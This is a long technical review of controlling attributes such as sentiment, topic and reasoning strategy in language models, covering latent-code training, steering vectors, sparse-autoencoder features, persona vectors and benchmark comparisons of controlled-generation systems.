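Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so it would be useful to add a code to an existing one. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) try this in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, with problem-solving strategy as the attribute instead of sentiment. To add 3, 7, 2 and 8, for example, a model can work from left to right or add the numbers in pairs. A model trained on both kinds of solution will produce both, but has no input for choosing between them.

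Their method builds a router, a generator and an encoder from copies of the finished base model, each with small additions. Given a problem x, the router r(z|x) gives a distribution over codes, and the generator g(y|x, z) writes the solution y using a code drawn from it. During training, the codes come from the encoder q(z|x, y), which takes both the problem and the solution as input.

Starting from a pretrained decoder makes collapse worse. The decoder of an ordinary sentence VAE starts with random weights and uses the code at first, but Altabaa and Lafferty's generator can already produce the right distribution of solutions without a code. Ignoring z is therefore an optimum of the standard objective, and training starts very close to it. When Altabaa and Lafferty trained with the ELBO, the solutions remained valid, but the KL fell and the code was only weakly related to strategy. Optimus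 also had a pretrained decoder, but its training included long periods without a KL penalty.

### Giving more weight to surprising tokens

Altabaa and Lafferty change the reconstruction loss so that it concentrates on the tokens that the base model finds hard to predict. The surprise at token t is

bₜ = −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the base model. The new loss is

(1/c) × E[Σₜ aₜ × (−log g(yₜ | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))] + β × KL(q(z|x, y) || r(z|x)).

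The constant c is the base model's average loss per token. The weight aₜ mixes a uniform weight with one proportional to bₜ^γ, and another factor keeps the overall scale the same. If the generator's predictions match the base model's exactly, the first term averages 1, so this term measures the fraction of the base model's loss that remains once the code is known.

Suppose a solution has ten tokens, and the first determines which of three equally likely strategies it follows. The base model's surprisal is 1.10 nats (ln 3) at the first token and perhaps 0.02 nats at each of the others. With γ = 1 and no uniform part, the first token gets 55 times the weight of any other. A code that reveals the strategy would remove 86% of the ordinary loss and 99.7% of the weighted loss.

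The value of β matters as well. For the unweighted loss in nats, Altabaa and Lafferty show that, apart from approximation errors, the total is

H(y|x) − (1 − β) × I(y; z|x),

where I(y; z|x) is the information that the code adds about the solution. The ordinary ELBO has β = 1, so this information brings no benefit, which agrees with the bits-back argument. Below 1 it does bring a benefit. But a smaller β wasn't enough by itself. In tests with models that started from random weights, they tried values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the ordinary objective did poorly with all of them.

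### Does a code keep its meaning?

The experiments use six kinds of problem: adding a list of numbers, sorting, finding a path on a grid, solving linear equations, converting numbers to another base and adding three-digit numbers. Each can be solved with three strategies. Altabaa and Lafferty trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on solutions that used all the strategies, then split the trained models. A program can label the strategy from the written steps, and they used these labels only for evaluation. Probes on the base models could already detect the strategy, especially where the solutions differ.

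They require that different codes lead to different strategies for the same problem, and that one code lead to the same strategy for different problems. A setting for sentiment has to meet much the same requirements.

They test whether a code's meaning stays constant by drawing a code for one problem, reusing it for another problem of the same kind, and checking whether the two solutions follow the same strategy. If the code had no effect and the three strategies were equally common, the strategies would match about 33% of the time. A generator that always used the same strategy would score 100%, and their other main measure, the share of valid solutions, wouldn't detect this. However, this is an unlikely explanation, because the codes of solutions with different strategies moved into separate regions during training.

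With the new loss, codes carried their strategy over from one problem to another, and the solutions remained valid. With the ordinary ELBO, the solutions also remained valid, but the strategy did not carry over. When Altabaa and Lafferty reversed the weighting, so that predictable tokens counted most, the codes kept their meaning less well. This supports their explanation that the choice of strategy shows up mainly at surprising tokens. Weighting by surprise alone sometimes raised the loss on the other tokens, so they recommend keeping a uniform component in the weighting.

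### Where the method fails

The code's meaning stayed constant only within one kind of problem. The same region of the code could stand for one strategy in sorting and an unrelated one in addition. A linear classifier could separate all the strategies only when it received the kind of problem as well as the code. The main test doesn't penalise this, because it compares only problems of the same kind. This is not a major defect for sorting and addition, whose strategies have little in common anyway, but it would be for sentiment, because users would expect the same setting to produce praise on any subject.

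Their theoretical analysis includes two further failures. If a superficial feature, such as the solution's length or formatting, carries more information than the strategy, the objective can favor a code for that feature. A code whose meaning changes from problem to problem can also be just as informative as one whose meaning stays the same, so information alone does not favor the consistent code.

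Simplicity could favour the strategy in both cases. Altabaa and Lafferty prove that training recovers the strategy if every competing code is sufficiently harder for the router and generator to implement. With β = 0.1, for instance, a competitor that carries one more nat of information would need a combined penalty for poor fit and complexity that is more than 0.9 nats higher. The loss they train with has no complexity term. In the theorem, that term stands for whatever preference for simple solutions the network and its training have, and they acknowledge that they haven't established a formal link to real training.

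### From strategies to sentiment

Their tasks also make the attribute they look for unusually easy for a code to capture. The benchmark allows exactly one written solution for each combination of problem and strategy. A perfect base model would therefore have at most 1.10 nats of uncertainty per solution, all of it about the strategy, so a code would have practically nothing else to store. By contrast, sentiment accounts for at most 1.9% of the loss in Bosc and Vincent's Yelp reviews.

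Weighting by surprise could even be harmful for reviews. The surprising tokens in a review are often names, dishes and the first few words, so giving them extra weight would strengthen the encoder's tendency to memorise the opening. A review can also express its sentiment through many fairly predictable words, with no clear branching point. Altabaa and Lafferty leave open how well their method would work on open-ended reasoning, and reviews are even less like tasks with three known strategies.

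## Does a pretrained model hold a sentiment or topic direction that can be turned up or down?

Pretrained language models generally have a direction for sentiment in their hidden states, even though they are trained without labels or a latent code. Moving the hidden states along this direction while the model writes can change the sentiment of the text. But steering sentiment this way is much less reliable than detecting it. For some inputs, the effect is weak or reversed, and pushing too hard reduces the text to repeated words.

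### Why predicting words requires inferring the kind of text

The coin example is consistent with sentiment or topic directions, because inferring the hidden attribute Z from the preceding symbols greatly reduces a model's loss. On strings of ten symbols, a model that ignores Z and gives every symbol a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 6.93 nats. A model that infers Z as it goes has a loss of 3.94, and one that knows Z from the start has a loss of 3.25. Being told Z saves at most 0.69 nats per string over inferring it. Next-word prediction therefore gives a model a strong incentive to estimate hidden attributes from context, even though it gives little incentive to use them as an input.

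Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, apply this idea to whole documents. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept c, such as "Wikipedia biography", which determines how the text unfolds. A model that predicts such documents perfectly has to give the same probabilities as

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, c) × p(c | text),

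where the sum runs over all concepts. The last factor is an estimate of what kind of text this is. The model that cannot see Z in the coin example predicts the next symbol in the same way. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses the same formula and gives style as an example of a hidden concept.

Xie and colleagues wanted to explain how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". They proved that, if the right concept is distinct enough from the others, each further example reduces the relative weight of the wrong concepts until only the right one matters. On a small artificial dataset, LSTMs and Transformers both learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data.

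The theory specifies which probabilities a model should output, but not how the network stores its estimate of c. In the coin example, each 1 in the string adds ln 9 ≈ 2.20 to the log odds of Z = 1, and each 0 subtracts the same amount. A network could store this running total as a position along one direction in its hidden state. Adding 2.20 to that total from outside would have the same effect as one more 1 in the string, and would provide the input for Z that the model otherwise lacks. The probes that read topic from plain LSTMs fit this account, though they don't show that changing the hidden state would change the topic.

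### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network for about a month on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network, an LSTM variant with 4,096 units, predicted the text one byte (roughly one character) at a time.

They then ran labelled texts through the finished network and trained linear classifiers on its final state. By checking how much each unit contributed, they found one that corresponded to sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A threshold on this value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. They used the labels only to find the unit and set the threshold.

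To test whether the unit could control sentiment, Radford and colleagues held it at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text. At 1, one review began "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, another called a purchase "A waste of time and money". The negative reviews sometimes contained praise, such as "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. They printed random samples but did not report how many had the requested sentiment.

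The accuracy on IMDB also doesn't show that the unit represents more than wording, because an older classifier based on sequences of up to three words scored 91.87%. Radford and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews because they wanted a model that represents sentiment well. They consider it unrealistic to expect the same from a model trained on novels.

It is surprising that sentiment ended up in a single unit, since Locatello and colleagues' theorem implies that good predictions alone don't favour one set of axes over another. Radford and colleagues suggest that the LSTM itself may favour one set, because its gates act on each unit separately.

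### Sentiment directions in Transformers

In a Transformer, the sentiment direction usually involves many units. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for it in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. They put positive or negative words into the same template, producing sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and recorded the hidden state at the adjective.

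Two of their five methods for finding a direction used no labels. K-means divides the hidden states into two groups and takes the line between their centres, while principal component analysis takes the direction along which the states vary most. In the first layer of GPT-2, the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.83 and 0.95 with the labelled difference of means, where 1 means identical and random directions scored about 0.01. However, all the sentences shared a template and the researchers had chosen the adjectives, so sentiment was almost the only thing that varied. In less controlled text, a more prominent contrast can displace sentiment.

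The direction also reflects how negation changes a word's sentiment, which a fixed list of positive and negative words could not capture. Tigges and colleagues took 27 examples of negation, such as "don't doubt it", and compared the negated word's position along the K-means direction in the first and tenth layers. In 96% of the examples, the word had moved from one side to the other.

To test whether the model uses the direction, they took two texts with opposite sentiment and exchanged only the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

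h′ = h + [(h̃ − h) · d] d.

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h and h̃ are the hidden states for the two texts. The table shows how often this reversed the predicted sentiment in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the best layer for each method. The real reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

| How the direction was found | Labels | Template sentences | Real reviews |
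|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised to reverse the prediction | yes | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | yes | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | yes | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | no | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component analysis | no | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | – | 0% | 0.6% |

The directions found without labels clearly have an effect, and they do almost as well as the probe and the difference of means. But on real reviews, each of the four directions reverses fewer than one in five predictions.

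Tigges and colleagues also removed the optimised direction from every token and layer of a larger Pythia model. Accuracy fell to 62% on reviews the model had classified perfectly, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have gathered sentiment there from the surrounding words, as it would need to do to represent an attribute of the whole text.

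These tests concern classification. To steer generated text, Tigges and colleagues started with a favourable review and subtracted increasingly large multiples of the direction from GPT-2's first layer. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed at least partly coherent, but this was an illustration and not a measured result.

### From contrasting prompts to a steering vector

The term "steering vector" comes from earlier work on GPT-2, described in *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026). It originally meant a vector that makes the model reproduce one particular sentence when added to its hidden states. The difference between the average of these vectors for positive Yelp reviews and the average for negative ones gave a vector for sentiment.

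A common method today is contrastive activation addition, which Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, set out in detail. Applied to sentiment, it would work like this:

1. Write n pairs of prompts that differ only in sentiment, such as "I loved the film" and "I hated the film".
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the hidden state h at a chosen layer, at the last token.
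3. Subtract the negative state from the positive one in each pair and average the differences: v = (1/n) × Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)].
4. While the model writes, replace the hidden state at that layer with h + λv and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

A positive λ turns the attribute up and a negative λ turns it down. The subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share, such as the subject, but keeps every consistent difference. If the positive prompts are also longer, the vector will partly represent length.

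The choice of layer affects whether steering can do more than change the vocabulary. If we ignore normalisation, adding λv to the final hidden state, just before the output matrix, changes the logit of each word w by λ × (v · u_w), where u_w is the word's vector in that matrix. A given word's logit therefore changes by the same amount in every context, much as in TopicRNN. If λv is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers can still take the context into account. This may be why Tigges and colleagues found that their directions transferred best to real reviews in the middle layers.

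### Steering as a change in the odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connect steering vectors with the hidden-concept account. If the position along a direction represents the log odds of a concept, adding a vector shifts these odds by a fixed amount, whatever the text. That is equivalent to changing the prior probability of the concept. Examples in the prompt add evidence instead, so the two effects should add up:

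ln [p(c | text) / p(not c | text)] = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α).

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. The constants a, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

The formula was tested on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as a narcissist. At strengths not used in the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

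The formula implies that the effect of a push depends on how likely a favourable review was to begin with. If the log odds of a favourable review are −4, the probability is 1.8%. Adding 2 raises it to only 12%, but adding 6 raises it to 88%. An opening full of complaints would therefore need a stronger push than a neutral opening. The formula failed at high steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini. The experiments measured single answers, and their only sentiment task was classifying sentences, so they don't show how well the formula describes the writing of a whole review.

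### Inputs that respond weakly or backwards

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average and still fail in many cases. Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality and the behaviour of AI assistants. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how the intended answer's logit changed relative to the other answer's.

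The effect varied widely within every dataset. In several, steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half the questions. One cause was how the answers were labelled. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the intended answer was A or B, so the vector shouldn't have favoured either letter, but steering often worked much better towards one of them. The favoured letter differed between datasets. When the researchers added instructions to the prompts, the vectors still worked reasonably well, but usually less well than without them.

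Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict these failures, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on 36 similar datasets. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated positive from negative examples. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also finds that separation predicts success, across several families of models.

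Both measures can be computed before generating any text, so they are useful for rejecting bad vectors. Sentiment seems a good candidate by these standards, since even methods that use no labels find nearly the same direction for it. But neither set of multiple-choice tests includes writing with a requested sentiment.

### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A steering vector requires someone to name the attribute first and write contrasting examples. A sparse autoencoder instead finds thousands of candidate directions without labels and leaves the naming for later. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the equations for a hidden state x:

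z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc) and x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec.

The vector z has many more components than x. The function σ sets a component to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero components of z),

so the network has to rebuild each hidden state from a few active features. Each feature f has its own row w_f of W_dec, which is a direction in the language model's hidden states.

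The features have no names at first. Usually, another language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The public website Neuronpedia collects these descriptions.

To steer, a program sets the chosen feature to a fixed value α, rebuilds the hidden state and adds back the part that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, and the result is

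x′ = x + (α − z_f) w_f.

Steering with a feature therefore means steering with a vector learned without labels. The only difference from the earlier formula is that the strength depends on how active the feature already is.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods with prompting and finetuning. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's descriptions. For each concept, a larger language model wrote texts that contained it, which served as positive examples for the methods that need them.

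Each steered model then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Half the instructions served to choose the strength and the other half to measure the result. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

which is zero if any rating is zero. An answer that only repeats the name of the concept therefore scores nothing if the judge gives it 0 for fluency.

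The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (finetuning through small added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and to steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
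| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but had the lowest steering score in the table. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) describes a similar gap for empathy, where directions that a probe can detect shift automated empathy scores only partly.

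Word counts detect AxBench's concepts almost as well as the best methods do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions often refer to particular words and miss more abstract properties, which may partly explain the poor results for autoencoders. This focus on particular words also means that AxBench tests something closer to topic than to sentiment.

As the strength increased, relevance to the instruction fell for every method. The concept rating kept rising in the later layers but rose and then fell in the earlier ones.

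### Choosing features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that many features did badly at steering because they only detect patterns in the input. One feature was active on the word "primary". Turning it up far enough made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature made the model more likely to output the word "hair". At a suitable strength, the model wrote a sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd, and at a higher strength it wrote "hair hair hair".

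To tell such features apart, they multiply a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to see which words it promotes. They then turn the feature up strongly after the neutral opening "In my experience," and check whether one of those words becomes likely. The result, called the output score, needs only one run of the model and no labelled examples. Features with high scores were mostly in the last third of the layers.

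They repeated AxBench on the larger model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

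Selection accounts for a 1.9-fold improvement at layer 20 and a 1.2-fold improvement at layer 31, less than the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe. The rest must come from other differences in how they steered. Selection also removes concepts that have no good output feature, so the higher averages cover an easier set of concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead renamed the features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the features that were active in posts with that tag, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums the steered model scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting. This is some of the best evidence that features learned without labels can control topic. However, they used only tags with at least 50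 posts, so naming a feature took more labels than the twenty Xu and colleagues needed for sentiment.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the autoencoder features with the highest statistical scores for a concept gives worse steering than other choices can. An autoencoder can split one concept among several features, and features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well.

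The ratings contain errors. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that were clearly about the requested topic but had a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, students tended to rate some aspects more generously than the model did. Jørgensen and Hansen still regard steering with features as a form of controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

### Vectors trained to imitate a prompt

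In 2025, a steering method called HyperSteer narrowly overtook prompting on both AxBench models. It trains a second network that takes the prompt and a written instruction and computes the change to make to the hidden states. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, scored higher with simpler changes. They first measured what a prompt does inside a model by having the model answer with an added instruction, running the same answer through it without the instruction, and taking the difference between the two sets of hidden states. The instruction changed the hidden states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector shifts them equally at every token.

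Their method keeps a single direction v per layer but lets the strength depend on the current hidden state:

h′ = h + α × max(0, h · w + b) × v.

Training adjusts v, w and b so that the steered hidden states match those the instruction would have produced. The best version steers at every layer. These are its scores on layer 20 of AxBench, though for this version the layer only determines which 500 concepts the test uses.

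| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Trained vectors, every layer, constant strength | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors, every layer, variable strength | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The gains over prompting came from expressing the concept more strongly, and the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. Constant vectors at every layer did nearly as well, so most of the improvement over the difference of means comes from training and steering at more layers.

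Other results suggest that these scores are realistic. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the larger model and obtained 1.079, almost the original score. On the smaller model, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reached 0.867 with a lightweight method called a shift adapter and 0.914 with LoRA, both above the original prompting score. However, all these methods train on texts that already show the concept. Another model wrote those texts, which avoids human labelling but requires a model that can already write them on request.

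### Vectors from a description of a trait

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, turn this dependence into an automatic procedure. The user describes a trait in plain words, and a language model produces the rest of the material. Heyman and Vandeputte, who used the procedure in their own tests, describe its main steps:

1. The program generates 20 questions for building the vector and another 20 for testing it.
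2. It also generates five instructions that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite.
3. The model to be steered answers each building question ten times under each instruction, which gives 1,000 answers of each kind.
4. A language model judges the answers, and the program discards those that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction.
5. The difference between the average hidden states of the two groups is the persona vector.

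The same steps could produce a vector for "enthusiastic" or "disappointed" without any rated reviews. The description also specifies which attribute the vector should represent, which unlabelled text alone can't do.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To compare the methods fairly, they adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed each trait, out of 100.

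| Method | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vectors, every layer, variable strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At this level of coherence, the plain persona vectors are much weaker than the instructions. When Heyman and Vandeputte accepted a coherence of 80 out of 100, the scores rose to 46.1, 49.8 and 74.8. Reporting only those scores would make the vectors look considerably better than they are.

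### Stronger sentiment or more emotional words?

Recent tests on emotion and sentiment are harder to interpret because a score can rise for several reasons. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) builds vectors for eight emotions, including joy and anger, and tests them in three models on 80 scenarios per emotion. Stronger steering consistently made the answers more emotional. But adding "wonderful" to every sentence of a text would also raise its joy score, even if the writer's attitude to the subject stayed the same.

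Arad and colleagues' main measure outside AxBench has this problem most directly, because it counts how often the words a feature promotes appear in the text. They had to exclude steering strengths that produced more than three such words per text on average, and divide the count by perplexity when choosing among the rest. Perplexity is only a partial safeguard, because repeated words may be easy for a strong language model to predict.

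*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures sentiment directly, in sentences completed by models without instruction training. The paper relies mainly on automatic classifiers and does not analyse fluency or relevance in depth, so a high sentiment score doesn't guarantee coherent text. It also notes that language models are less reliable as judges in languages such as Javanese and Sundanese, where they may rate a sentence differently from a native speaker.

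## Is an instruction enough, and how do the methods compare on the same test?

Most people who want a favourable review from a current language model ask for one, and they usually get it. Models are much less precise about the degree of an attribute, such as how favourable the review is, and changing one attribute often changes others.

An instruction plays the same role as one of CTRL's control codes, but users can word it however they like instead of choosing from a fixed list. Using an instruction alone is called zero-shot prompting, while few-shot prompting adds a few example texts.

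### Where the supervision went

A model trained only to predict web text may continue an instruction instead of following it, so developers train it further, usually in two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which pair instructions with good answers. In the second, people compare or rate the model's answers, another network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely. LLaMa2 70B Chat went through both stages, with two reward models, according to Michela Lorandi and Anya Belz in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*.

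The model is therefore supervised on following instructions in general, rather than on sentiment. Users don't need rated reviews, but the model learned from demonstrations as well as unlabelled text, and some of those demonstrations probably asked for a cheerful or critical tone.

### Metadata and labels written by models

Information that already accompanies web pages can also replace labels, as it did for CTRL, but the resulting codes may not cover the requested topic. Lorandi and Belz wanted texts about world news, sports, business and science. CTRL had no code for world news, and its nearest codes to sports and business were Fitness, Finance and Legal. Its texts were on the requested topic 40.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four.

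Another substitute is to have a model write the labels. Kim (2026), in *VA-DPO*, did this for emotion, described by two numbers from −1 to 1: valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated it is). The method has four steps:

1. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, for a requested valence and arousal.
2. A second model estimates the valence and arousal of each answer.
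3. The program forms pairs in which one answer is clearly closer to the request than the other.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model to make the closer answer more likely relative to the other one.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance from the requested emotion was 33% lower than with an instruction and 25% lower than with examples in the prompt. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not change. Nobody labelled the training pairs by hand, but the scoring model had learned from EmoBank, a collection of texts that people had rated for emotion.

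### Twelve systems on the same openings

Published results for controlled generation are hard to compare because each paper tends to use its own openings and classifier. Lorandi and Belz therefore ran twelve systems under the same conditions. They began with 380 papers and kept those that had a new method for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, as well as public code and a trained model. They then added two often-cited systems and two instruction-following models, Falcon 40B Instruct and LLaMa2 70B Chat.

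The specialised systems intervene in different places. Prior CTG learns a code for each attribute and turns it into a prefix for GPT-2. DisCup also learns prefixes, using a classifier's output. GeDi compares how likely each next word is under the desired attribute and under its opposite. DExperts makes a similar comparison using two extra language models, one trained on texts with the attribute and one on texts without it. BOLT learns numbers to add to the logits, CAT-PAW adjusts the strength of control from word to word, and PPLM alters stored activations.

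Every system continued the same four sets of openings, with three random seeds. The sets were 35 openings from the PPLM paper, 5,000 neutral ones from web text, 1,571 from short stories and 625 from captions. The averages weight each set by its size, so the web openings count for 69% of the result. The prompted models got a minimal instruction to write a fluent English text that started with the given words and had, for example, "positive sentiment".

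Control effectiveness is the share of texts that a classifier assigns to the requested attribute, averaged over three classifiers. Diversity is the share of distinct words, word pairs or word triples. For fluency, Lorandi and Belz prefer a measure called SLOR to perplexity:

SLOR = (1/n) × [ln p(x) − ln p_u(x)],

where p_u(x) is the product of the probabilities that the n tokens have without any context. A rare word lowers both terms, so SLOR penalises it less than perplexity does. The choice matters for the prompted models. Falcon's sentiment texts had an average perplexity of 3,119, compared with 17 to 129 for the specialised systems, but its SLOR was in the same range as theirs.

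### Sentiment

The table gives control effectiveness in percent, with guessing at 50%. DistilBERT, T5 and DeBERTa are the pretrained networks behind the three classifiers.

| System | Average | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Distinct word pairs | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 38.8% | 12.0 |
| DisCup | 91.5 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 52.8% | 11.4 |
| GeDi | 91.2 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 62.8% | 11.5 |
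| LLaMa2, zero-shot | 90.7 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 32.3% | 12.9 |
| LLaMa2, few-shot | 82.1 | 82.4 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 41.8% | 12.6 |
| Falcon, zero-shot | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 33.2% | 12.7 |
| PPLM | 73.8 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 32.7% | 12.9 |
| Falcon, few-shot | 65.8 | 66.3 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 42.1% | 11.6 |
| BOLT | 63.6 | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 43.0% | 13.2 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 33.8% | 10.7 |
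| DExperts | 50.4 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 56.1% | 11.9 |

Given a one-line instruction, LLaMa2 scored within two points of the best system, which was trained on sentiment labels. Four of the seven specialised systems in this test did worse than LLaMa2, although Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose models. Using an instruction does require a much larger model, as LLaMa2 takes up 138 GB of memory, compared with about 7 GB for Prior CTG.

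Adding examples to the prompt made both models worse, perhaps partly because of the examples themselves. In Falcon's prompt for web openings, the "positive" example is a sentence about the cooling of the Moon's interior, and the "negative" one gives the size of a sail that a company plans to fly. Neither expresses sentiment. The same sentences also served as examples of science and business, which they suit better.

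### Topic

| System | Topics tested | Average | Range over the three classifiers | Distinct word pairs | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | all four | 84.3 | 80.2–87.0 | 47.9% | 11.1 |
| GeDi | all four | 84.0 | 80.7–85.8 | 61.9% | 11.5 |
| PPLM | science only | 72.1 | 65.9–81.9 | 36.2% | 13.1 |
| CAT-PAW | science only | 62.0 | 55.2–72.6 | 38.9% | 13.0 |
| LLaMa2, zero-shot | all four | 55.6 | 47.6–59.9 | 31.5% | 13.4 |
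| LLaMa2, few-shot | all four | 51.1 | 46.2–53.7 | 41.3% | 12.5 |
| Falcon, zero-shot | all four | 45.9 | 38.8–50.3 | 33.3% | 12.8 |
| CTRL | all but world news | 40.6 | 38.9–42.2 | 4.2% | 15.0 |
| Falcon, few-shot | all four | 39.0 | 35.1–41.0 | 42.8% | 11.6 |

PPLM and CAT-PAW generated text only about science, the easiest topic for every system, so their scores aren't comparable with the others'. CTRL's diversity is low partly because longer texts repeat more word pairs, and its texts could be up to 256 tokens long, compared with 50 to 100 for most of the others.

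The prompted models did much worse on topic than on sentiment, especially for business and world news. One likely reason is that all three classifiers learned their topics from AGNews, where "World" means international news. A prompt asking for a text on the topic "World" doesn't specify that meaning. GeDi's published topic results also used AGNews, so its "World" category is probably much closer to the classifiers'.

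### Gaps from the published scores

Six of the systems had originally reported results on one of the same sets of openings.

| Attribute | System | Published | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Prior CTG | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Sentiment | DisCup | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Sentiment | DExperts | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| Sentiment | BOLT | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| Sentiment | PPLM | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Sentiment | CAT-PAW | 52.1 | 65.2 |
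| Topic | Prior CTG | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| Topic | CAT-PAW | 49.1 | 76.5 |

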